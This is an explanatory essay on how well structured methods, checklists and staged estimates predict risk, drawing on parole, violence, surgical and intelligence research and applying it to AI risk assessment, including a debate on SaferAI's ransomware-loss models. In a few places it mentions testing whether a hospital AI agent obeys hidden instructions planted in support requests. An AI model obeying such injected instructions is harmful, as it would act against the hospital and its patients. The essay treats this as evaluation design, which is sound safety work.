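A method can be good at ranking cases by risk and still misjudge how large the risk is. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided predictions, covering 33,657 patients. Surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die, but they consistently overestimated the risk. A hospital could use their predictions to decide who needs the most careful monitoring, but it shouldn't quote their percentages to patients.

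### Assessors who agree and are wrong

In an invented example, five assessors working without a set method estimate how often a support request with hidden instructions would make the hospital agent lock files. Their estimates are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Later tests show that the true rate is 20%.

The company then gives them a scoring rule that it wrote for its chat assistant. The rule scores skill at writing attack code but not who can send text to the model. Using it, the assessors estimate 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%, so they now agree almost perfectly but are all badly wrong.

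The average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (average estimate − truth)² + variance of the estimates

In percentage points, the result is 1² + 164 = 165 without the rule and 15² + 0.4 = 225.4 with it. Inter-rater reliability concerns only the variance, which the rule almost eliminated. The company could also have averaged the first five estimates to get 21%, which is nearly right, but averaging the second five gives 5% because all the assessors make the same mistake.

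In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, experts and AI models used the same violence checklist to score invented cases. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did, and they consistently gave higher risk scores. Because the offenders didn't exist, nobody could check which scores were more accurate.

### Meehl's argument about combining information

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that there are only two ways to turn information about a person into a prediction. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines the facts. In the clinical method, a professional weighs them informally. Researchers can compare the two by applying both to the same people and checking the predictions against what happens.

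In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a scoring rule with professional judgement, the earliest such comparison known to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. For each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in the man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

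Meehl found about 20 comparisons of clinicians with a mechanical method. By his count, the mechanical method did at least about as well in all but one. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, statistically combined the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the version Grove and Meehl described in 1996, the mechanical method was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the two were nearly tied in the other 64. A method counted as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

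The design of the comparison favoured the clinicians, who always had at least as much information as the rule used and in most studies had more. The reviewers left out studies in which the two methods had predicted outcomes for different people. Long experience and extra training made little difference to how well clinicians did against the rule.

Meehl recognised that a professional may know something decisive that the rule omits. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the man has just broken his leg. Similarly, someone assessing an AI system might learn that a hospital shares one password among all its technicians, which no item on her checklist covers. She would be foolish to ignore this. But clinicians in the studies could also act on unusual facts, and on average they still did no better than the rule, possibly because they made exceptions too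 often.

For AI, the main limitation is that these studies compare ways of combining facts. They don't show that it helps to split a scenario into stages, or to give an assessor a list of questions if she then weighs the answers herself. Formulas with weights derived from data did better than simple unweighted sums, but nobody has the data to derive such weights for AI catastrophes.

One early study is closer to what AI assessors could do. In 1941, Phyllis Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. She set the weights by judgement, drawing on studies of how earlier patients had fared, and some items were vague impressions of character. The scale was right for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission and 85% of the 139 who did not improve, while the psychiatrists were right for 52% and 49%. So a rule can beat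 experts without optimal weights or precise inputs, though AI assessors may have less evidence from past cases to guide their choice of weights.

### Predicting violence with and without a list

Courts and psychiatric hospitals often need to know whether someone is likely to be violent. A psychiatrist can rely on her judgement alone, or use an actuarial instrument, which turns set factors into a score and usually a probability. She can also use structured professional judgement, in which she works through a set list of factors and then decides for herself whether the risk is low, moderate or high. Most AI checklists resemble structured professional judgement, since the assessor has to answer every question but can weigh the answers as she likes.

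*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for 24,847 people in 73 samples from 13 countries. It covered nine common instruments, some actuarial and some for structured professional judgement. Participants were followed for about four years on average, and 23.7% offended.

The instruments for violence identified 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but identified only 36% of the others as low risk. Rates of violence varied between samples, with a median of 32%. In a group of 1,000 people at that rate, the results would be roughly:

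| | Became violent | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or high | 294 | 435 |
| Rated low | 26 | 245 |

Only about 40% of those rated moderate or high became violent, close to the median of 41% that Fazel and colleagues found. About 90% of those rated low stayed non-violent, close to their median of 91%. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because 68% of the whole group stayed non-violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the instruments alone to decide on detention or release.

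The same instrument would produce a much higher proportion of false alarms if the harm were rare. If only ten of the 1,000 people became violent, it would rate about 643 people as moderate or high risk, and only nine of them would become violent. An assessor looking for the one dangerous AI release in a hundred would have the same problem unless her method was far better at recognising safe releases.

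Fazel and colleagues found no evidence that actuarial instruments and structured professional judgement differed in accuracy. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes Laura Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies, which had a similar result. This is encouraging for AI checklists because it suggests that a final human judgement need not make an assessment less accurate if the assessor has first worked through a good list, though the factors on the lists in these studies came from decades of research on who becomes violent.

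The 2012 review had no group of unaided clinicians, so it can't show that either kind of instrument beats unaided judgement. Earlier research didn't settle the question either, though many people thought it had. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined nine reviews that favoured structure and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Of the 46 underlying studies of unstructured judgement, 89% had a high risk of bias, and two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Many used a substitute for a clinician's prediction, such as a decision to release someone, which may depend on the law or on how many beds are free.

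The same group then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which covered 31 studies that compared the two directly, with a total of 45,673 judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. This is the best evidence in the field that structure improves accuracy. Because it concerns total scores, it supports adding up the answers more directly than weighing them by intuition.

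Studies by a tool's designers deserve some caution. Palo Alto University describes a 2013 meta-analysis in which designers' studies reported about twice the predictive validity of independent studies. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed a conflict of interest. People who propose methods for assessing AI have also done much of the testing of those methods.

More accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions. For example, a correct "high risk" rating will not prevent reoffending if staff give the person the same supervision as everyone else. *Risk assessment tools*, from the Manchester Metropolitan University research unit MMUPERU, summarises a 2018 review of 12 studies on what happened after institutions adopted such tools. The reviewers found too little good evidence to establish whether the tools reduced reoffending.

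### Two results for the same surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist mainly prompts action. Before an operation, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks for allergies and makes sure any antibiotics have been given on time. Researchers can therefore measure the checklist's effect on patients directly.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before a checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

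*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found almost no change in deaths or complications after 101 hospitals adopted the checklists. It compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted rate of death within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

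Ontario's death rate was already low, but chance is unlikely to explain why its results differed from the first study's. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is hard to reconcile with the first study's fall of nearly half.

Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a randomly chosen control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could explain some of the first result. Those hospitals had also volunteered for a research project and had help introducing the checklist, whereas Ontario made hospitals report publicly whether they used it. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that the checklist probably failed there because teams had not actually used it, regardless of what they had reported.

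Leape's explanation is plausible, since a nurse can tick a box without doing the check. A later randomised trial also supports the view that the checklist can work. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) describes how the checklist was introduced to surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. But a regulator that requires AI developers to complete a checklist would have the same problem as Ontario. It would need to check that developers had done the work, for example by asking for the records of a red-team exercise.

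The surgical trials also studied checklists of actions that reduce risk, rather than checklists for estimating it. Giving an antibiotic, for example, prevents infections whether or not anyone estimates the risk. The nearest equivalent for the hospital agent would be a rule that someone must test the backups and remove unneeded permissions before each release. Such a rule could make the agent safer even if the assessors' estimates of its risk did not improve.

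### Tests of intelligence techniques

Intelligence analysts have problems more like those of AI assessors. They judge rare events, often with little evidence, and their opponents try to mislead them. In the 1970s, Richards Heuer developed a structured technique for them at the CIA called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The technique is supposed to stop her from looking only for evidence that supports her first idea.

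In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis, and signs that it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

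Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported similar results in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Analysts trained in ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but analysts without this training gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The researchers cut the average error by 61% by afterwards adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts.

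The two papers share researchers and a similar design, so they are weaker evidence than two independent trials. The analysts in the experiments were also new to ACH, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Because ACH is meant to help spot deception, it might do better when someone is. Still, intelligence agencies recommended ACH for decades before anyone ran such tests, because it seemed rigorous. Techniques for assessing AI could easily be recommended for the same reason before anyone tests them.

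Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, explained that such techniques might fail because many of them correct for bias in only one direction. An analyst warned about overconfidence may become underconfident, and agencies have no measure that would reveal this. CARMA's rule of taking the highest of several assessors' estimates has the same weakness.

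Chang and colleagues also questioned whether filling in a table reduces random error. An analyst with five hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence has to make 60 small judgements, and may be inconsistent in any of them. The researchers suspected that dividing a problem up in this way would make judgements less reliable on balance, but they stressed that nobody had tested this for the techniques in use.

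### Agreement among people who rate AI

Research on AI has so far concentrated on whether raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked separately, using the same detailed criteria to score each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

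Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. For a single rater, the coefficient ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it only to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

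The coefficients make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, since the scores deviated by only about half a point on average. If 360 answers are all about equally safe, raters can be within a point of each other and still have a coefficient near zero, because there are few real differences to detect.

The psychiatrists plainly disagreed, though, on how clearly the answers set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, and to 96% of the answers that another rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

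Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no measurement can resolve. They are right that measurement can't settle which standard is better, but agreement among the psychiatrists might be easy to improve. If the criteria had included "Does the answer state that it comes from an AI?", all three psychiatrists would probably have given the same reply nearly every time, though they might still have disagreed about whether the reminder made anyone safer. The study had no comparison group of psychiatrists working without shared criteria, so it is unclear how much the criteria helped, if at all.

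Many researchers don't measure agreement between raters properly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Five more reported only the percentage of cases in which raters agreed, which doesn't correct for chance either, so by a plain reading 31 papers lacked such a measure.

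The correction matters because raters often agree by luck. Suppose two people each pass 95% of an agent's actions as safe, choosing at random. They will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time without having looked at a single action. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is zero, although "90.5% agreement" would look excellent in a report.

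The figure of 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 had rated nothing themselves. Several of the 26 also used a fixed program to score agents, so they had no second rater to compare. Such a program gives the same score every time, but the score can still be wrong. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks, which found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of them.

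Caban also had three language models classify the papers and compared their answers with his own. The four agreed well on which measure of agreement a paper used (Krippendorff's α, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.834), but less well on whether that measure suited the study (α was 0.536). Deciding whether a measure is suitable takes judgement, whereas its name is printed in the paper. Even the models' factual answers need checking, because 8–10% of the quotations they gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

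Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose replacing questions that call for judgement with questions that can be checked, wherever possible. An assessor would check whether anyone has tested for bias and how many bias incidents there have been, instead of estimating how likely one is. Their framework has 64 such factors. Caban's results suggest that assessors would agree more on these than on an overall likelihood. That agreement would not show that the total score predicts incidents, as the example of the five assessors with the wrong scoring rule illustrates.

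### What must hold for the older findings to apply

To argue from parole and psychiatry that a scoring rule will predict harm from AI better than an expert can, four premises are needed.

The first is that someone can observe the outcomes. Parole boards learn who is arrested again, though they miss crimes that nobody reports. An AI developer may never learn that a ransomware group used its model, and no developer has seen the kind of catastrophe its safety policy is meant to prevent. Without outcomes, researchers can measure whether assessors agree but not whether they are right.

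Second, the people who write the rule must get feedback in time to correct it. In the violence studies, feedback took about four years on average. After that long, hardly anyone would still be using the AI models a developer had scored.

Feedback also affects how well people predict in these comparisons. Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial tool. After each of their 50 predictions, the participants learned whether they were right, which practising clinicians almost never do. In a new study in 2020, Lin and colleagues found that tools did significantly better than people who got no feedback.

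The third premise is that a factor that predicted harm last year still predicts it this year. A man's previous convictions don't change when a formula starts to include them, but a developer can train a model to do well on a test that counts towards its score, and attackers can switch to a route that the rule ignores. Giving a model new tools or permissions can also change what a high score means.

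Finally, working out reliable weights requires many separate cases. Burgess had 3,000 parolees for his 21 factors. A developer with 20 confirmed cases of misuse could not work out reliable weights for Murphy and Matthews' 64 factors, because countless sets of weights would fit those cases equally well. Thousands of copies of one model would not count as separate cases.

For catastrophic harm from AI, all four premises fail or nearly fail. That doesn't mean experts should go back to unaided judgement. Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to learn. A specialist who has never seen an AI catastrophe has not had that chance. Neither checklists nor unaided judgement has a record of accuracy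 here, so the case for a checklist has to rest on its coverage and how easily it can be audited.

For narrower questions, the premises are much closer to being true. Testers can run thousands of trials a day to see whether the hospital agent obeys hidden instructions, using many kinds of instruction and several models. Before each round, a developer could ask some assessors for an unaided prediction and others for one based on a scoring rule, then compare both with the results. Within a few months, the developer would know which group predicted test results more accurately, but this would not show which group better predicted what criminals would do.

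## Staged estimates compared with direct estimates

The research on parole and psychiatry leaves open whether an expert should estimate next year's ransomware losses stage by stage or give a single figure. In 2026, a researcher at SaferAI argued about this with a critic on the online forum LessWrong, where SaferAI had posted a summary of its work.

### The argument over SaferAI's method

In Murray and colleagues' method, a formula combines experts' estimates of the separate factors and stages. Fabien Roger, who does empirical research on AI safety, suggested telling the experts everything a new AI model can do and asking them directly for the median annual risk. He guessed that direct estimates would be more accurate, especially when the experts know more about the model than its benchmark scores. He thought, for example, that people could learn little about the potential impact of Anthropic's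 Claude Mythos Preview from its scores.

Jakub Krys of SaferAI distinguished between the quality of the experts' answers and the calculation that follows. Experts in SaferAI's workshops had said that narrower questions were easier to reason about, and groups agreed on them more easily. But Krys was not sure whether the calculation would lose these benefits.

Roger called ease of agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, which the organisers chose. Suppose two experts give the same answers to questions that assume firms' defences stay constant, and those answers produce the $113.4 million of the ransomware example. One of the experts may expect early losses to prompt firms to improve their defences, so she might say $60 million if asked for the total directly.

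Krys replied that experts may also disagree about a total because they are imagining different attacks. Even narrow questions cause some of this confusion, and he expected a broad question to cause more. If everyone first agrees on the scenario, the remaining disagreement is about the numbers. But he conceded that different interpretations might be useful, because averaging over them would cover more of what could happen. He wrote that he had no good counterargument and that "we haven't tested it".

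He also argued that a single figure doesn't show where the risk comes from. SaferAI wants to work out how much each factor contributes to the total, so that people can decide which safeguards and tests to put first. Krys argued that an explicit model shows more clearly where experts disagree than simply asking them what they think drives the risk. Roger also wanted experts to explain their predictions, with rough calculations if they liked, because this makes the predictions easier to audit. He and Krys disagree about whether a fixed formula should then determine the answer.

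Roger's main objection to a fixed formula is that it can leave out considerations that would each change the result massively. Higher profits attract more attacks, and heavy losses make firms defend themselves better. His other examples include:

- criminals may already have attacked the easiest targets
- governments or companies may intervene drastically if losses become very high
- AI may make new kinds of attack possible
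- defenders may use AI to find flaws in their own software, but fail to install the repairs in time

He expected an estimate that accounted for such effects, whether in a model or in the experts' own judgment, to be much more accurate than one that omitted some of them to make the procedure clearer.

Krys agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are fixed. SaferAI could add links between the factors, such as between profit and the number of attacks, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and the harm from poor estimates could outweigh the benefit. He doubted that direct estimates would do better, because the experts would have to work out all these effects in their heads.

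Roger, who said he didn't know the field well, suspected that a formal model wouldn't be much better than asking one capable group, such as METR, to estimate the risk as best it can. Krys hoped to use both approaches in future and adjust the staged models in light of the direct estimates. SaferAI hadn't done so because it lacked the time and the money to pay cybersecurity experts. Comparing the two sets of estimates would show where they differ, but someone would have to compare both with what happens to find out which is closer to the truth.

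### How errors in the factors combine

The ransomware example has seven factors: the number of groups, their attempts, four stages and the harm per success. Suppose an expert puts each factor 25% too high. The errors multiply, so the total is 1.25⁷ ≈ 4.8 times what it should be, and the estimate without AI is $143 million instead of $30 million. Each of the seven answers would still look roughly right on its own. An assessor who adds a 25% safety margin to every factor gets the same result.

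Errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25, independently of the others. The total is then wrong by a factor of 1.25 in 55% of cases, and by less than a factor of 2 in seven cases out of eight. It is wrong by a factor of 4.8 in one case in 64.

To allow for errors that are partly connected, it is easier to work with logarithms. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of each factor, n is the number of factors and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, then for the total:

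σ(total) = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With seven factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.25, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | A factor of 1.8 |
| 0.5 | A factor of 3.3 |
| 1 | A factor of 4.8 |

An expert whose direct estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 3 would be more accurate if she split the question into stages, provided her errors in the stages were independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, her staged estimates would be slightly less accurate than her direct ones. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* makes a similar comparison for probabilities and gives a formula for how random error in the combined estimate depends on the parts.

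MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, listed three conditions that favour dividing a question into parts: the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts are not strongly positively correlated.

The last condition is doubtful for AI. An expert who overestimates how useful a model is to criminals will probably do so at every stage. Krys acknowledged that SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent, so their range of results could be too narrow. Taking each set of values from one expert preserves some of the connection between the factors, but it can't correct for optimism or pessimism that all the experts share.

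More careful estimates of the known factors can't make up for a missing one. Suppose experts estimate all seven factors exactly but assume that profits stay the same, and a rise in profits then doubles the number of attacks. The estimate is half what it should be. If each of the seven factors instead has a typical error of 25%, the typical error in the total, including the effect of the missing factor, is a factor of about 2.5. Years of research that removed all seven errors would reduce it only to a factor of 2.

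A direct estimate can include the missing effect, but only if the expert thinks of it. In the experiment with the car that won't start, even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to causes that the researchers had removed from the tree. An expert asked for one total has no tree to consult. Roger's argument is therefore a strong reason to include known effects in a formula, but it doesn't show that experts will remember those effects without one.

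### Experiments with large numbers

In 1975, Armstrong and two colleagues reported that dividing a question into parts usually made estimates more accurate and rarely made them worse. One of their test questions was how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. A 1988 study by MacGregor and others also found a benefit.

MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed both studies and found that the benefit of staged estimates depended on the problem. Six problems in the 1988 study, such as how much petrol Americans used, had very large answers on which people disagreed widely. Direct estimates for these were wrong by a factor of 99 on average, and staged estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and less disagreement, such as the number of doctors, direct estimates were slightly better, wrong by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for staged estimates.

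They then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to estimate quantities directly or in parts. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse if the estimate is too low, so that a perfect answer scores 1. Six of the ten results were:

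| Quantity | True value | Direct error ratio | Staged error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide each year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

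Staged estimates were more accurate for five of the six very large quantities, but less accurate for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median gain for the large quantities as about 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about fourfold.

The immigration problem shows how dividing an estimate into parts can fail. The calculation used the US population, which a direct guess did not require and which people typically got wrong by a factor of nearly two. The parts were no easier to estimate than the total, and their errors were not independent.

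People are so bad at judging very large numbers that almost any familiar starting point may help. The 1975 paper itself misprinted the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Its authors missed the error, and other papers repeated the figure without question.

Splitting an estimate into parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. People who estimated in parts expected 33% of their answers to be that close, but only 9% were.

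Dividing the estimate into parts helped when the quantity was large and uncertain, as annual damage from ransomware is. But the participants weren't experts, and a specialist who reads loss reports every week may already have a good sense of the total. The size of the answer also depends on the unit, as MacGregor and Armstrong recognised. A loss of $30 million is 30,000,000 if the question asks for dollars, but 30 if it asks for millions of dollars.

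The results support dividing the estimate for the case without AI into stages, since experts have some records for several of them. The support is weaker for the case with AI, because nobody has good data on how a new model changes each stage. The experiment suggests that if the parts are no easier to estimate than the total, dividing the question could make the answer worse.

### Experiments with probabilities

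Krys also cited a textbook on expert elicitation that lists studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence for asking narrower questions. He noted that the studies were old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. One of them, *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996), reports two experiments that compared direct estimates with estimates conditional on a related event.

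For example, someone estimating the chance that attackers will lock a hospital's files next year might first consider whether criminals will find a serious flaw in the hospital's software. If she puts the chance of a flaw at 30%, the chance of an attack with the flaw at 40% and the chance without it at 10%, the overall chance is:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

Kleinmuntz and colleagues found that staged estimates were more reliable and more accurate than direct ones. They attributed this to the calculation, which reduced random errors and made the answers less extreme.

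This is good evidence for considering separate cases, but weaker evidence for multiplying stages. The calculation above is a weighted average, so if the estimates of 40% and 10% are both a quarter too high, the overall chance is also a quarter too high. If seven factors are multiplied together and each is a quarter too high, the result is about 4.8 times the correct value.

A more recent experiment concerned opponents' decisions, which Roger thought a fixed model would handle badly. In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in Spain whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call elections, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. The participants' pay depended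 partly on how accurate their forecasts were.

For each event, a participant completed four tasks:

1. Estimate the chance that the person will act.
2. Estimate the lowest chance of success at which the person would be willing to act.
3. Estimate the chance that the action would succeed.
4. Estimate again the chance that the person will act.

Gomez and colleagues then used four rules to turn the second and third answers into a forecast. Suppose a participant thinks that May would call elections if she had at least a 40% chance of winning, and that her actual chance is 60%. Under the strictest rule, May always acts when her chance of success is above her minimum, so the forecast is 100%. Another rule divides the chance of success by the sum of the two answers, which gives 60%. A third rule, common in economics, gives 55%, and the fourth gives a figure above 50% that depends on the participant's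 self-rated knowledge of the subject.

They compared the forecasts using the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one forecast is:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Three of the rules gave better average scores than the participants' first direct estimates. The strictest rule did worse, because a forecast of 0% or 100% gets the worst possible score when it is wrong. Whether dividing an estimate into stages helps can therefore depend on how researchers combine the same answers.

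The improvement may have come largely from moving the forecasts closer to 50%. The rule that gave 55% in the example always gives a forecast between 27% and 73%, whatever the participant answers. Gomez and colleagues note that the rules seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best, and that about half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25. The researchers could have tested whether the extra questions added anything by moving each direct estimate partway towards 50% and comparing the results with those of the three successful rules.

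In 69% of cases, participants kept their first estimate after working through the parts. When they changed it, their average score improved by 0.05. Thinking about the parts may help people who are willing to reconsider, but participants chose whether to revise. Everyone also gave a direct estimate first, which may have influenced their later answers. The 288 initial direct forecasts covered only three events, so one surprising decision could have changed a third of the scores.

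### Subquestions for AI forecasters

AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions, allowing larger tests. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, randomly chose 500 questions about politics, business and other current events. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, which the language model GPT-5 researched and answered. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then forecast the main event once with this material and once without it.

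The subquestions improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly redrew the 500 questions at random, the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the gain significant, although researchers usually require at least 95%. The gain came entirely from better calibration, meaning that Gemini's stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. Gemini became slightly worse at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

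The subquestions also brought in more research, most of it done two days after the original, so the gain might have come from the additional information rather than from dividing the question. A fairer comparison would have given the model the same amount of extra research, done on the same day, without any subquestions.

Even if the subquestions did help, the experiment didn't test a method like SaferAI's, because Gemini read the answers and made an overall judgement instead of combining them with a formula. It could therefore ignore an unhelpful subquestion or consider something that none of them covered. This is closer to the process Roger favours, in which narrow answers inform the final estimate without determining it.

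Choosing the subquestions is itself a problem. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on, for 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They compared these with the questions on which repeated forecasts actually disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled between them at random.

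For the basketball games, the models had read all the reports the forecasts relied on, so missing information can't explain that result. Reber and colleagues did not measure whether better subquestions would have made the forecasts more accurate, and human experts might choose better ones. But their result is a reason to let forecasters add questions as they work instead of fixing the whole list beforehand.

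### A fair test for AI risk

Researchers could compare staged and direct estimates of AI risk using losses that become known within a year. They would give cybersecurity experts the same information about a new model, past attacks and current defences, then randomly assign them to three groups:

| Group | What the experts estimate | Who or what produces the total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Losses over the next 12 months | Each expert |
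| Staged | Attackers, attempts, stages and harm | A formula fixed in advance |
| Staged, then free | The same parts, then the total | Each expert, after seeing the formula's result |

The third group matters because the participants in Spain who revised their answers and the AI forecaster with subquestions both made a free judgement after considering the parts. If this group did best, SaferAI could keep its narrow questions but stop treating the formula's result as final.

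All three groups should have the same time and pay, because a direct estimate made in ten minutes would be a poor comparison with weeks of staged work. The direct group could read, make rough calculations and discuss the evidence, as long as nobody gave them a set list of stages.

The staged and direct groups must also predict the same quantity. Victims hide many attacks, so the experts should estimate reported losses, and the staged group's formula would need a factor for the share that victims report. The researchers would also have to add year-to-year variation to the simulated range before comparing it with a single year's losses.

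Researchers could compare staged and direct estimates by scoring dollar estimates with the error ratio and questions such as whether losses will exceed $50 million with the Brier score. A single total would be very weak evidence about which method is better, so they would need separate questions for different countries, industries and kinds of attack. Even if one method were closer to the truth on 60% of questions, they would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because one widespread software flaw could raise losses in many countries at once, so the answers would not be independent.

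Afterwards, the researchers could compare the staged group's answers with any records of each factor. If attacks had doubled after ransoms rose, and the staged group had missed this because its questions assumed constant profits, Roger's objection would have been right in that case. If the direct group had missed it too, Krys would have been right to doubt that experts can work out such effects in their heads. Attempts would be the hardest factor to check because records are lacking.

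The test should also cover Krys's claim that staged estimates are better at showing where risk comes from. Each group could predict which of several safeguards would stop the most attacks on a copy of a firm's network, and testers could then try each safeguard. A group might be good at predicting total losses and still choose the wrong safeguard.

### What the test could not settle

Researchers could not tell from reported losses how much of the harm was due to AI, because nobody can observe the same year without the new model. A method could predict total losses accurately and still get the uplift wrong. Researchers would need controlled trials of individual stages to check the uplift estimate.

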